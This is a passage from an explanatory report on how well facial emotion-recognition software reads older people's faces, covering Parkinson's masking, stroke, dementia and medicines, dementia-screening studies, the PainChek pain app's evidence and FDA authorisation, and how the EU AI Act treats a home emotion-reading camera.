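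| Movement (action unit) | Found by coders | Found by software | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brow lowered (4) | 393 | 300 | 63% | 67% |
| Cheeks raised (6) | 174 | 31 | 15% | 67% |
| Lip corners pulled up (12) | 50 | 47 | 40% | 28% |
| Lip corners pulled down (15) | 33 | 69 | 55% | 19% |
| Eyes closed (43) | 56 | 136 | 71% | 19% |
| Average of 20 units | 110 | 73 | 36% | 43% |

The software's average F1 score was 0.32. It missed nearly two-thirds of the movements, and more than half of those it reported were wrong. If it reported "4 and 15" for the woman in the living room, it would be right about the lowered brow (4) two times in three and about the downturned lips (15) one time in five.

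The faces were also easy to read, because the researchers had left out people who wore glasses, had hair across the face or did not react consistently to the heat. The "older" group had an average age of only 52, and the software's precision was already significantly lower for them than for the younger group. Lautenbacher and colleagues add that Taati's group tried two other programs on older people in pain and found similarly poor agreement with human coders.

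FaceReader does much better on posed faces. In *Assessing the convergent validity between the automated emotion recognition software Noldus FaceReader*, Skiendziel, Rösch and Schultheiss (2019) found that the same version classified 80 per cent of posed emotional expressions correctly. Newer versions may have narrowed the gap. For now, Lautenbacher and colleagues would use such software only to help a human coder work faster, with the coder checking each suggestion.

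### Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's disease makes movements slower and smaller, including those of the face. Doctors call the effect on the face hypomimia or facial masking. According to *The Story behind the Mask* (Bianchini, Rinaldi and colleagues, 2024), it usually begins with less blinking. Spontaneous smiles then become rarer, and eventually the face may hardly move, with wide eyes, parted lips and flattened folds beside the mouth.

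Parkinson's disease can make a person's face less expressive without dulling the feeling behind it. *Problems with Facial Mimicry Might Contribute to Emotion Recognition Impairment* describes an experiment in which people with Parkinson's and healthy people watched funny videos. The patients' faces were significantly less expressive, but they reported about as much amusement as the healthy group. *Social Symptoms of Parkinson's Disease* describes another test, in which participants received a surprise gift. Seventy-three per cent of the patients smiled, compared with 84 per cent of the healthy group, and only 36 per cent of the patients gave the kind of smile that wrinkles the corners of the eyes.

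Software that labelled every one of these faces correctly would still underestimate how happy the patients were. It might also overestimate their displeasure. Patients asked to smile while smelling something foul were worse than healthy people at covering the negative expression with a positive one. If a patient's face is neutral for most of the day, a network also has many chances to make the mistake Wang found, labelling an older neutral face sad or angry. Nobody seems to have measured how often that happens with masked faces.

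People also misread faces masked by Parkinson's disease. *Mapping spontaneous facial expression in people with Parkinson's disease* reports that the more severe the masking, the more peers and clinicians see the person as depressed, apathetic, anxious or bored, whatever the person is like. *Stigma and social symptoms in Parkinson's disease*, a review, adds that observers judge people with masked faces to be cold or cognitively impaired, and mistake the lack of a smile for depression.

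This undermines the usual safeguard of having a person check the alert. If a daughter gets the message "Sad today", visits her father and finds him looking glum, she will think the software was right even if he isn't sad. She would have to ask him how he feels to find out. Retraining the software on masked faces would not help if the annotators misread those faces in the same way.

A person with Parkinson's disease who has a masked face may also be depressed, because mood disorders are among the symptoms of the disease. A system that learned to ignore flat faces would miss that depression. But facial expression can also be reduced in patients who are not depressed. In *Deficits in the Mimicry of Facial Expressions in Parkinson's Disease*, Livingstone, Vezer and colleagues (2016) used electrodes to measure facial muscle responses in 27 patients without depression. The patients' muscles still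 responded more weakly to pictures of emotional faces than those of healthy people.

### Stroke and one-sided weakness

A stroke can weaken one side of the face, usually the lower part more than the forehead. One corner of the mouth then droops, and a smile lifts only the other. Software may classify the drooping corner as sadness. It may also mistake the one-sided smile for contempt, because that is the textbook expression of contempt, which some networks include as an eighth category. So the software is again likely to err towards negative emotions, this time even when the person is smiling.

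Most of the evidence comes from facial palsy in general, which has other causes besides stroke and can also affect the forehead. *Towards Facial Gesture Recognition in Photographs of Patients with Facial Palsy* describes a test of a neural network on pictures of 45 patients showing the six basic emotions. The network was right 23.9 per cent of the time, not far above the 16.7 per cent expected from guessing. After training on faces with palsy, it reached 66.6 per cent, ranging from 72 per cent for mild cases to 62 per cent for severe ones. A home product would need to know that the person has palsy to use the retrained version. Placing facial landmarks is also a problem. For *Artificial Intelligence Analysis of Symmetry and Emotions in Facial Palsy Patients*, researchers used a program designed to measure facial symmetry and had to correct its points by hand.

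Human observers make the same kind of error. According to *Facial Emotion Recognition in Patients with Post-Paralytic Facial Synkinesis*, conversation partners attribute negative emotions to people with facial palsy even when they are smiling. The 20 to 30 per cent of patients who don't fully recover develop synkinesis, in which an intended movement triggers an unintended one, such as an eye closing during a smile. A program that counts muscle movements would record both as expression.

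A baseline recording is of limited help if it captures only posed expressions. Bianchini and colleagues explain that the brain controls deliberate and emotional expressions through partly separate pathways. Damage to the motor areas often weakens a smile made on request but spares a spontaneous one, while damage to other areas, such as the thalamus, can weaken the emotional smile. If an installer asks a stroke survivor to smile for the camera, her smile may look quite different from the one she makes when she laughs at a joke.

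A face that droops suddenly is the most dangerous case, because it can be a sign of a stroke in progress and calls for an ambulance. The seven usual labels don't include stroke, so the living-room camera would classify the drooping mouth as sadness, average it with the rest of the day's readings and send the daughter a message about her mother's mood.

### Dementia, apathy and medicines

Dementia can make a person's face more or less expressive. *Automated analysis of facial emotions in subjects with cognitive impairment* (Jiang, Seyedi and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier studies in which people with Alzheimer's disease became more expressive as their cognition declined, once the researchers had allowed for apathy, a loss of interest and motivation. Dementia with Lewy bodies often makes the face slack. Several of the earlier studies found that people with Alzheimer's disease still felt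 the emotion that a picture or film was meant to produce.

Two studies using software reached opposite results on whether people with cognitive impairment have more neutral expressions. Jiang and colleagues filmed 493 people looking at ordinary pictures on a tablet, and their software rated the cognitively impaired group as sadder, angrier and less often neutral. In *AI-Assisted Analysis of Spontaneous Affective Facial Responses for Cognitive Status Assessment*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) showed emotional videos to 60 people in Taiwan. During a cheerful 14-second clip, the software detected a positive expression in 13 of 20 healthy people, four of 20 with mild cognitive impairment and none of the 20 with dementia, all of whom it rated as neutral. During a sad clip, it detected a negative expression in 12 healthy people but only one person in each of the other groups.

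Differences in method may explain much of the disagreement. Jiang and colleagues averaged the network's probabilities over every frame, so a mouth that always turns down slightly would raise the sadness score throughout. Their network was also trained on AffectNet, and the impaired group was about six years older, an age difference that by itself would tend to raise scores for sadness and anger. Yang and colleagues compared each person with their own neutral face and counted only a clear change lasting two seconds, so a permanently downturned mouth would not register. Someone whose resting face looks unhappy and seldom moves could therefore score as sad in the Atlanta study and as neutral in the Taiwan study.

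Yang and colleagues did not ask participants what they felt. Those with dementia may have enjoyed the clip without showing it or needed more than 14 seconds to take it in. Four of the 20 did show a positive expression during a 52-second clip.

A person with apathy may feel less, so a flat face can be an accurate sign. In *Correlations Between Facial Expressivity and Apathy in Elderly People With Neurocognitive Disorders*, Zeghari, König and colleagues (2021) used software to look for a link between apathy and reduced facial expression in 63 people. Yang and colleagues cite the work as evidence of an association. But an apathetic person is not necessarily sad. A system that reports "neutral" suggests that nothing is wrong, and one that reports "sad" suggests sadness when the problem may be apathy alone.

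Some expressions, such as that of pain, do not fade. In a review of pain studies, Prkachin and Hammal found that the same few muscle movements distinguish pain from no pain whether or not a person is cognitively impaired, but human observers often fail to use them. *Problems of video-based pain detection in patients with dementia* (Kunz, Seuss and colleagues, 2017) reports that professionals consistently underestimate other people's pain and identify it no better than people with no experience of pain care in dementia. Software that misses most muscle movements would also underestimate pain.

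Medicines can also change facial expressions, which makes emotion harder to read. Kunz and colleagues warn that psychotropic drugs, which many people with dementia take, can make subtle expressions harder to detect. Antipsychotics can cause a mask like that of Parkinson's disease. If a doctor prescribes one for a restless care-home resident and her face then moves less, her "sad" and "angry" readings would probably fall. She would seem from the chart to feel better, when she might only be sedated. In some studies, levodopa, the main drug for Parkinson's disease, improves facial movement, so a man who starts taking it might smile and frown more with no change in mood.

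Yang and colleagues sensibly excluded people who had Parkinson's disease, had facial paralysis after a stroke, or took psychiatric medicines likely to affect their expressions. A care home that bought such an emotion-reading system would have many residents in each of these groups.

### Screening for cognitive impairment

If illness changes the face, software might detect the illness from that change. This is appealing because a camera is cheap, while a proper assessment requires a trained person and often a brain scan or a sample of spinal fluid.

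In the study by Jiang and colleagues, 256 of the 493 people scored 24 or less on a standard 30-point cognitive test, and the rest scored higher. These are the areas under the curve for telling the two groups apart, where 0.5 is chance:

| Information used | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Emotion labels | 0.609 |
| Features from inside the emotion network | 0.657 |
| Years of education | 0.642 |
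| Age | 0.669 |
| Age and network features | 0.677 |
| Time spent looking at what had changed in a picture | 0.729 |

Age was slightly better than facial analysis at identifying impaired people. The researchers describe the facial signal as largely independent of age, but adding it to age did not significantly improve the results. If scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a test with an area under the curve of 0.657 that detected 80 per cent of impaired people would also flag about 61 per cent of the others.

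The software also sorted 232 clinic patients, 74 of whom had Alzheimer's dementia, into five diagnoses. It was right 27.6 per cent of the time at best. This is above the 20 per cent expected from random guessing, as Jiang and colleagues point out, but below the 32 per cent that a program would have scored by giving every patient a diagnosis of Alzheimer's dementia.

*AI-Based Facial Emotion Analysis for Early and Differential Diagnosis of Dementia* (Bergamasco, Coletta and colleagues, 2025) used better diagnoses, some of them confirmed by spinal fluid tests, but included only 64 people. The software tracked how positive and how aroused each person's face looked as they were presented with 28 pairs of pictures and sounds. It distinguished people with mild cognitive impairment from healthy controls with 76.0 per cent accuracy, and people with dementia from the controls with 73.6 per cent accuracy.

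The dementia result doesn't show that the model can detect dementia, because the model almost certainly missed all ten people who had it. The other 28 of those 38 people were healthy, so calling everyone healthy would be right 73.7 per cent of the time. It would also give an F1 score of 0.424, averaged over the two groups, which is exactly what the paper reports.

The result for mild impairment is better than chance, but age could explain it, because the impaired group averaged 68 and the healthy group 59. If ages in each group followed a bell curve, calling everyone over 64 impaired would be right about 73 per cent of the time without a camera. Bergamasco and colleagues also report 75.4 per cent accuracy in telling Alzheimer's disease from other causes of impairment. Age is a less obvious explanation for that result, but it comes from 36 people and the best of three models.

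The highest score by far comes from *Passive Dementia Screening* (Cenacchi, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which used 300 public online clips of people talking, half of them by people who said they had dementia. The software measured blinking and movements of the mouth, brows, eyes and head rather than naming emotions. The area under the curve was 0.953 and accuracy was 85.7 per cent. The published rates imply a test set of 91 clips, in which the software correctly flagged 37 of 48 people with dementia and wrongly flagged two of 43 others.

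If these error rates are accurate, the method would make a useful screening test. Among 1,000 older people, 80 of them with dementia, it would correctly flag 62 and wrongly flag 43 of the other 920. But the false-alarm rate is based on two errors in 43 clips, so the true rate could be 15 per cent, which would mean 138 wrong flags.

The labels are a bigger worry because nobody confirmed the diagnoses, and the comparison group consists of people who had not mentioned dementia. Cenacchi and colleagues say that both groups cover a wide range of ages, but they do not report matching the groups, and they did not test for differences between demographic groups. Someone talking about their dementia may well be answering an interviewer beside the camera, while someone making a video diary looks into the lens. Eye movement was one of the two most informative signals, so the software could have learned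 partly to recognise interviews. Comparing people with and without dementia in the same kind of interview would show whether it had.

The confidence scores are poor too, with a calibration error of 0.268, although the researchers call this reasonable.

Parkinson's disease looks like a more promising target, because doctors already examine the face when diagnosing it. In *Automated video-based assessment of facial bradykinesia in de-novo Parkinson's disease*, software analysed video of newly diagnosed, unmedicated people talking freely, and distinguished them from healthy people with 78 per cent accuracy. That is still far from accurate enough for a diagnosis, but changes in the face can precede the diagnosis by up to ten years in people with a sleep disorder that often leads to the disease, according to *Interaction- and asymmetry-aware facial blendshape analysis for objective quantification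 of Parkinsonian hypomimia*.

### One flat face, several causes

A woman could have a masked face for years before anyone knew she was ill. Nobody would know to adjust the emotion-reading camera in her living room for it, so the camera would record the symptom as her mood.

Accuracy is only part of the difficulty. In a hypothetical example, a program watches 1,000 older people and reports, without error, only whether each face is flat.

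| Group | People | Share with a flat face | Flat faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 20 | 60% | 12 |
| Depression | 70 | 40% | 28 |
| Neither | 910 | 30% | 273 |

Of the 313 people with flat faces, 28 (9 per cent) are depressed, compared with 7 per cent of the whole group. Most of those with flat faces are resting or watching television, and a sharper camera would not change that.

*Measuring dynamic emotional experiences in response to media stimuli* reports that facial coding software separates pleasant from neutral reactions about as well as electrodes on the face do, but is less sensitive to the difference between unpleasant and neutral ones. Lewinski (2015), in *Automated facial coding software outperforms people in recognizing neutral faces as neutral*, found that people recognized neutral faces as neutral only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for software.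 Those faces were standard photographs, though, and Wang's results suggest that some programs lose this advantage on older faces.

Following one person over time narrows the possible causes of a change in their face. A droop that appears within minutes suggests a stroke, stiffening over months suggests Parkinson's disease, and a change in the week someone starts a new drug suggests the drug is the cause. But a face can also become less expressive over months because of depression, or because the person has begun spending more time in front of the television.

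The quickest way to tell masking from low mood is usually to ask the person, as the researchers did after the funny videos. But the answer may be unreliable in moderate or severe dementia, as Kunz and colleagues note about pain reports from people who score below 18 on a 30-point cognitive test. A carer then has to rely on other signs, such as whether the person still eats well, sleeps and reaches for a visitor's hand.

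## PainChek: a face-reading device authorised for nursing homes

PainChek is an app for phones and tablets that combines observations of this kind with a short scan of the face. It assesses pain in people who can no longer say they are in pain, but does not assess whether they are happy, sad or afraid. European law also treats pain as separate from emotion. PainChek is still the most useful comparison for an emotion-reading camera, because it reads the faces of older people with dementia and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it for nursing homes in October 2025.

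The app grew out of research at Curtin University in Western Australia, and carers have used it since 2017. Hoti, Vahia and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,125,022 assessments of 89,230 nursing-home residents, mostly in Australia, for their paper *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor to increased professional caregiver burden*.

Carers need a way to detect pain without asking. Resnick, McPherson and colleagues (2026), in *Pain Assessment in Nursing Home Residents Living with Dementia*, studied 156 residents of seven US nursing homes. They found evidence of pain in 13 per cent based on what residents said, and in 27 per cent based on observation. The difference could be because some residents were in pain but couldn't say so, or because observers mistook some other discomfort for pain.

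### One assessment

According to PainChek's *Conducting a Video Facial Analysis*, the carer first records whether the resident is at rest or has just moved. She then points the camera at the resident's face. When the app detects the face, a button turns green, and she presses it to start a three-second scan. The software looks for nine action units associated with pain, ticks the ones it finds and locks the list so the carer can't change it. She then fills in five checklists herself.

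| Checklist | Items | Completed by |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 9 | Software |
| Voice | 9 | Carer |
| Movement | 7 | Carer |
| Behaviour | 7 | Carer |
| Activity | 4 | Carer |
| Body | 6 | Carer |

Each item present adds one point, however strong it is. A total of 0 to 6 means no pain, 7 to 11 mild pain, 12 to 15 moderate pain and 16 to 42 severe pain.

The face can therefore supply at most 9 of the 42 points, or 21 per cent. A person would need to show seven of the nine facial movements to score "mild" from the face alone, and showing all nine would still score only "mild". The carer's 33 items can produce a score of "severe" even if the person's face doesn't move at all.

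The face scan can still change the result. Suppose a resident has just moved from her bed to a chair. The software records a lowered brow, tightened eyelids and closed eyes. The carer ticks crying, restlessness, distress, confusion and altered sleep. The total is 8, which counts as mild pain. Without the scan it would have been 5, which counts as no pain.

Six of the carer's items, including altered sleep and changed routines, require her to know how the resident has behaved over the past week. If the score indicates pain, she might try medicine, a heat pack or a massage and then repeat the assessment. Under PainChek's guidance, she should consult the doctor if the score hasn't improved.

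The scan needs better conditions than a living room usually offers. PainChek's *Warnings and Cautions* specifies a well-lit room, a clearly visible face and a resident who keeps reasonably still. If the scan fails, the carer should correct the problem and try again. If it keeps failing, she should use another observational pain tool or come back later. Under the company's Australian instructions, she can also tick the facial movements by hand, for example when PainChek can't get a frontal view of someone lying in bed.

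The app also takes some learning. In *Towards person-centered pain management in dementia* (Félix, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), 19 Portuguese carers had two training sessions and then assessed a fictional resident. Eighteen completed the task, taking about five and a half minutes on average, though they had to describe what they were doing at the same time. Four of the 19 tried to add facial movements to a list that the software doesn't let users edit. Two of the five researchers had links to PainChek or its development.

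### The nine movements in everyday care

*Faces of Pain in Dementia* (Atee, Hoti and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study of the facial scan, covering 22,194 assessments of 3,144 people with dementia. Carers at 34 Australian care homes and two national dementia programmes made the assessments as part of their work, and PainChek supplied the data. The last column below, based on the published counts, shows how often the total score was moderate or severe when the software detected each movement.

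| Movement (action unit) | Present when score was "no pain" | Present when score was "severe" | Share of appearances with moderate or severe pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brow lowered (4) | 9.5% | 41.4% | 20% |
| Cheeks raised (6) | 21.3% | 42.1% | 12% |
| Eyelids tightened (7) | 10.7% | 48.6% | 20% |
| Nose wrinkled (9) | 3.4% | 27.9% | 28% |
| Upper lip raised (10) | 2.0% | 16.9% | 28% |
| Lip corners pulled (12) | 14.1% | 32.8% | 13% |
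| Mouth stretched sideways (20) | 1.7% | 21.2% | 35% |
| Lips parted (25) | 10.4% | 37.1% | 17% |
| Eyes closed (43) | 15.3% | 42.9% | 15% |

All nine movements became more common as pain scores rose, but each appeared in fewer than half of the severe cases. A sideways stretch of the mouth was the best single sign, but in about two-thirds of the assessments where it appeared, the total score indicated mild pain or none. Moderate and severe scores made up under 8 per cent of the assessments, so even a movement that is much more common in pain will often appear without it.

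Some of the nine movements also occur in other expressions. As Atee and colleagues point out, raised cheeks and pulled lip corners make a smile, and a lowered brow is part of the textbook sad face. A resident laughing with her mouth open could score three pain points. This does little harm in PainChek, because she would need four more points to reach "mild" and a carer is standing in front of her. Software that relied on the face alone would lack these safeguards.

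The percentages in the table also overstate the link between face and pain, because the total score includes the facial points. Atee and colleagues therefore compared the facial points with the carer's 33 items alone. Each extra facial movement went with only 0.23 more points on those items. Even then, the two scores may not be fully independent, because the carer sees the software's ticks before filling in the checklists.

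The study also doesn't show how well the software detects facial movements, because no trained coder checked its results. This matters because FaceReader missed nearly two-thirds of the facial movements in the hot-plate test. Atee and colleagues found that age had no significant effect on the likelihood of a high pain score. That is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out an age gap in detection, because software that missed more movements on older faces would have given those people fewer points.

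The carers' part of the score varies too. After statistical adjustment, average scores ranged from 7.2 (mild pain) at one care home or programme to 19.5 (severe pain) at another. Staff may have applied the checklists differently, although some homes may also have had residents in more pain, and the highest and lowest averages are imprecise.

### The US validation study

The company needed evidence from American nursing homes for authorisation in the United States. In *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool*, Mak, Burack and colleagues (2025) report results for 103 residents with moderate to severe cognitive impairment. According to PainChek's US labelling, the residents lived in five homes, four in Iowa and one in New York, and carers judged them unable to report pain reliably.

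Two raters assessed each resident at the same time, once at rest and once after movement. One used PainChek and the other used the Abbey Pain Scale, a paper form on which an observer rates six signs, including facial expression and vocalisation, from absent to severe. Neither rater knew the other's result or the resident's earlier scores. The plan was to repeat this weekly, up to ten times per resident.

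For the two lower levels of pain, the whole 95 per cent confidence interval had to lie above the study's target. For moderate and severe pain, only the estimate had to exceed it.

| Pain level | Agreement with Abbey rater | 95% confidence interval | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 88.7–96.8% | Interval above 85% | Met |
| Mild | 69.1% | 62.0–76.1% | Interval above 73% | Missed |
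| Moderate | 75.0% | 65.4–86.8% | Estimate above 73% | Met |
| Severe | 83.3% | 66.7–100% | Estimate above 73% | Met |

If the rule for mild pain had also been applied to moderate and severe pain, the app would have missed those targets too. Severe pain was so rare in the study that PainChek warns users the app's ability to assess it is uncertain.

Carers see only the app's answer, so they need to know how often each answer is right, which is called its predictive value. Mak and colleagues report predictive values of 75.5 per cent for "no pain", 89 per cent for "mild", 82.8 per cent for "moderate" and 38.3 per cent for "severe". If the Abbey ratings are correct, about one "no pain" result in four missed some pain, and most "severe" results were wrong about the level. The researchers attribute the low figure for "severe" to the small number of severe cases, which is probably right, but severe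 pain will usually be uncommon in nursing homes too.

On repeat assessments, PainChek's scores agreed with each other better than the Abbey scores did. The intraclass correlation, for which 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.73 for PainChek (95 per cent confidence interval 0.62 to 0.81) and 0.59 for the Abbey scale (0.44 to 0.71). The four pain categories were less stable than the scores:

| First PainChek result | Same result on repeat |
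|---|---|
| No pain | 82% |
| Mild | 56% |
| Moderate | 53% |
| Severe | 25% |

A resident's pain may have changed between the two assessments. But one point is enough to move someone across a cut-off, so a nurse who sees "mild" become "moderate" shouldn't assume that the pain has got worse.

According to the trial registration, PainChek sponsored the study and trained the raters in both tools. The published summary has five authors, two of whom work for the company. Makers of medical devices usually pay for such studies, and blinding the raters was good protection against bias. In its 2026 account of the study, the company said it was still preparing the full results for a peer-reviewed journal.

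### Agreement with another observer

The Abbey scale is a weak standard for comparison because it records an observer's opinion. A systematic review, *Psychometric properties of pain measurements for people living with dementia*, found only limited evidence for it overall, although different observers tended to give similar scores. In their 2023 review of PainChek for Canada's health technology agency, Brett and Severn note that UK national guidelines recommend two other scales instead.

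PainChek's developers also chose its cut-offs to match the Abbey categories as closely as possible, so the two tools agree partly by design. The US study was a fair test of whether that match holds for new people in another country, but it could not show whether either tool identifies pain correctly. If both raters mistook fear of being moved for pain, their scores would still have counted as agreement.

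This confusion could happen because many of PainChek's items are also signs of emotional distress. Hoti and colleagues counted 11 such items, including crying, restlessness and being distressed. A frightened resident who showed all 11 would score in the mild pain range even if the software detected no signs of pain in her face. So although the app is presented as measuring only pain, it can't fully separate pain from emotion.

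*Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients* (Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff, 2025) compared PainChek with two other pain scales, PAINAD and the Abbey scale. The researchers, led from Queen Mary University of London, observed 63 people with dementia. PainChek scores correlated with PAINAD scores at 0.53 when patients were at rest and 0.79 after they had moved, and with Abbey scores at 0.76 at rest. Sampson and colleagues conclude that the app is valid and reliable.

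Their figures also suggest that PainChek finds less pain than the other scales. With patients at rest, 14 per cent of PainChek assessments fell into one of its pain categories, compared with 43 per cent of patients on the Abbey scale and 40 per cent on PAINAD. The other scales may have been too sensitive, but the difference fits the US result, in which the app's results for mild pain often differed from the Abbey rater's.

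High agreement can also mislead when most people get the same result. Two researchers using PainChek on the same resting patients chose the same category 78 per cent of the time. Their agreement was only 0.15 after correcting for chance, because nearly everyone scored "no pain". It was 0.76 on another measure designed for such lopsided results. After movement, when more people showed pain, the chance-corrected figure rose to 0.42.

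None of these studies reports how much the facial scan contributes to the app's accuracy. Researchers could test this with existing data, because PainChek stores a separate score for each checklist. They could remove the nine facial points, adjust the cut-offs and see whether agreement with the other scales falls. If agreement hardly changed, that would suggest the app's accuracy comes mostly from the carer's checklist.

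There is one hint that scoring faces automatically may reduce bias. Brett and Severn describe an Australian study in which Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander residents had lower total pain scores than other residents. The difference disappeared when the researchers used only the automated facial score, so it may have come from how carers filled in the checklists. But earlier validation studies had fewer than 40 participants each, and 90 to 100 per cent of them were white. PainChek also acknowledges that participants in the US study were less diverse than the country's population.

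Brett and Severn also found no study showing that the app improved the treatment of pain, which is the reason for measuring it.

### The FDA's conditions

The FDA reviewed PainChek through its De Novo route, which is for devices with no equivalent on the market. The agency's order, reissued on 15 October 2025 to correct a regulation number, makes the app a prescription device. Only trained professionals, such as doctors, nurses, certified nursing assistants and physical therapists, may use it, and only for non-verbal nursing-home residents diagnosed with moderate to severe dementia.

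The FDA identified two main dangers. A falsely high score could lead to inappropriate treatment, and a falsely low one could leave a person in pain. To limit these risks, it set conditions for PainChek and any later device of the same type:

- The maker must test the device on the intended patients under the expected conditions of use. It must report accuracy and test-retest reliability against a relevant clinical reference.
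- Intended users must be able to operate the device and interpret its results from the instructions alone.
- The label must describe the people whose data trained the software and the people who took part in the clinical test.
- The label must name any groups for whom the device may not work as expected or has not been validated.
- The label must state that the device is not a stand-alone diagnostic tool, and that users should interpret its output alongside all other clinical information.

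In the *Introduction* to its US user guide, PainChek discloses that carers should not use the facial scan on people whose expression is limited by a stroke, Parkinson's disease or facial palsy, or on people with severe depression, anxiety disorders or schizophrenia. The resident must also be awake, which makes sense because the software counts closed eyes as a sign of pain.

The conditions set no minimum accuracy, and the agency authorised the app although it had missed its target for mild pain. They also don't require evidence that residents end up in less pain, but they do require the maker to publish enough for a nursing home to see where the app is weak.

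### What a living-room camera lacks

PainChek differs most from the living-room camera in that a carer is always in the room and supplies most of the score. The camera would send its message to a daughter who had not seen what happened. The web portal that stores PainChek's results provides no patient monitoring or clinical interpretation, according to the company's *Introduction* to the portal.

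Its maker would also struggle to meet the FDA's first condition, because emotion has no agreed clinical reference of the required kind. The Abbey scale and PAINAD are imperfect, but clinicians use them to judge pain at a particular moment. Depression questionnaires and interviews cover days or weeks, so they can't confirm that a woman was sad at three o'clock. A carer can also check a pain score by treating the pain and seeing whether the signs fade, but has no comparable way to check a message saying "Sad today".

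Continuous filming increases both the intrusion and the number of errors. In the US study, the app scanned each resident's face for about six seconds a week, and PainChek says the app analyses the face on the device without saving a photo or video. The living-room camera has the woman's face in view for 14 hours a week. In the US study, the app found pain in about 7 per cent of the assessments in which the Abbey rater saw none. At that rate, a person who was never in pain and had one assessment a week would get about four false positives a year. A camera that judged her face separately every hour for 12 hours a day would produce more than 300 a year.

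A home emotion reader is also meant to do far more than PainChek, which looks for signs of one state in one narrowly defined group and still needs 33 observations from a carer. The home device would try to distinguish several feelings using only the face, in anyone who bought it. Under conditions like the FDA's, its maker would have to test it in ordinary homes on people similar in age and health to its customers, and publish the results.

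PainChek's authorisation would not cover the woman in the living room, because she can speak and does not live in a nursing home. Atee and colleagues report that the company trains carers not to use the app on anyone who can reliably describe their own pain.

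## The European Union's rules on emotion recognition, applied to a home camera

PainChek entered American nursing homes as a medical device. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for software that reads emotions, whether or not it has a medical purpose. The Act bans some uses of AI and sets conditions for others that it classes as high-risk.

Suppose the living-room camera goes on sale in an EU country. It sends "Sad today" to the daughter's phone and to a care agency. The agency sends a carer to the woman's home every morning and uses the messages to plan extra visits. Under the Act, the camera's maker is the provider. The agency is a deployer because it uses the system under its own authority as part of its work. The daughter is not a deployer if her use is purely personal.

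### What counts as reading emotion

Under the Act, an emotion recognition system is one whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give "emotions" a broad meaning, so a maker can't escape the rules by reporting an "angry attitude" instead of anger. They count facial expressions, posture, voice, heartbeat and typing rhythm as biometric data. The software doesn't have to identify the person whose face it is reading.

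The living-room camera fits this definition. It would probably still fit if it gave a valence score instead of its seven labels, because a score for how pleasant someone feels also describes an emotion. The companion robot Ryan would fit too, since half of its score comes from the face.

The definition of an emotion recognition system excludes software that infers a mood from the content of typed text. A chatbot could ask the woman about her day, work out from her typed answer that she is lonely and tell her daughter, without meeting the definition. The woman chooses what to type but can hardly control her face all afternoon, which justifies the distinction better than accuracy does, since words were a better guide than faces in the robot experiment by Dragut and colleagues.

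### Smiles, pain and fatigue

The Act does not count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions. It also excludes detecting obvious expressions, such as a smile or a frown, unless the software uses them to infer an emotion. The Commission's examples of excluded systems include one that notices when a driver is falling asleep and one that a broadcaster uses to count how often its news presenters smile at the camera.

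This gives the camera's maker a reason to keep the product and change the wording of its messages. The daughter might receive "12 smiles today, usually 20" instead of "Sad today".

Whether that would work depends on the camera's intended purpose, which the Act takes from the maker's instructions, advertising and technical documents. If the maker advertises that the daughter will always know how her mother feels, the smile count is a means of inferring emotion and the camera is still high-risk. If the maker sells only the count and leaves the daughter to draw her own conclusion, the camera may well fall outside that category. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, advises companies to take care when deciding whether a state they infer is an emotion.

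A smile count might be the better product, because its maker would be claiming less and smiling appeared to be the more useful signal in the video-call experiment. But software can miss the movement that makes a smile, as FaceReader often did in the hot-plate test. If the product were outside the high-risk class, the AI Act would not require its maker to publish the error rate.

Pain is also harder to separate from emotion than the law implies, because a lowered brow can count as a sign of either pain or sadness. If two companies sold the same detector, one reporting "discomfort" and the other "sadness", only the second would be selling an emotion recognition system. A company that claimed to measure pain would probably have to follow the EU's medical device rules instead. A "tiredness" report for relatives might fall under neither set of rules.

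### The high-risk class

Outside workplaces and education, the Act generally permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk. In its draft, the Commission reports serious concerns about the scientific basis of these systems, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person's expressions vary. It lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability as key shortcomings. These correspond to three of the four tests in the 2019 review by Barrett and colleagues.

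The draft's examples of high-risk systems include police body cameras that flag an aggressive posture, cameras that monitor the mood of a concert crowd, and a smartwatch that tells its wearer whether she seems sad or bored. The smartwatch is high-risk even if only the wearer sees the result, so the home camera's maker couldn't avoid the rules by showing the message only to the woman herself.

The Act exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk, if they do one of four limited jobs:

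- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed
- detecting patterns in past decisions, without replacing human judgement
- preparing for an assessment

According to the draft, a system that evaluates the particular case does more than prepare for an assessment. This would count against the maker if it argued that "Sad today" is only preparatory because the daughter or the agency decides what to do about it. The exemption is also unavailable to any system that profiles people. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their health or behaviour, and a daily mood report does that. Having a human check each message would not change the classification.

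The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 2026) state that all emotion recognition systems are high-risk unless the EU's AI Act bans them.

Among other duties, the maker of a high-risk system must manage risks, use training data that suit the people the system is for, keep technical records and design the system so that a person can oversee it. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. For a camera intended for 82-year-olds, this reporting should reveal an age gap like the one Wang found. But the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy. It sets no numerical minimum and doesn't specify a reference label, so a maker could try to comply with a score on posed faces.

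A 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, makes testing easier by allowing companies to process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The maker could use health data to check whether the camera misreads people with Parkinson's disease, provided that no other data would work and that it deletes the health data afterwards.

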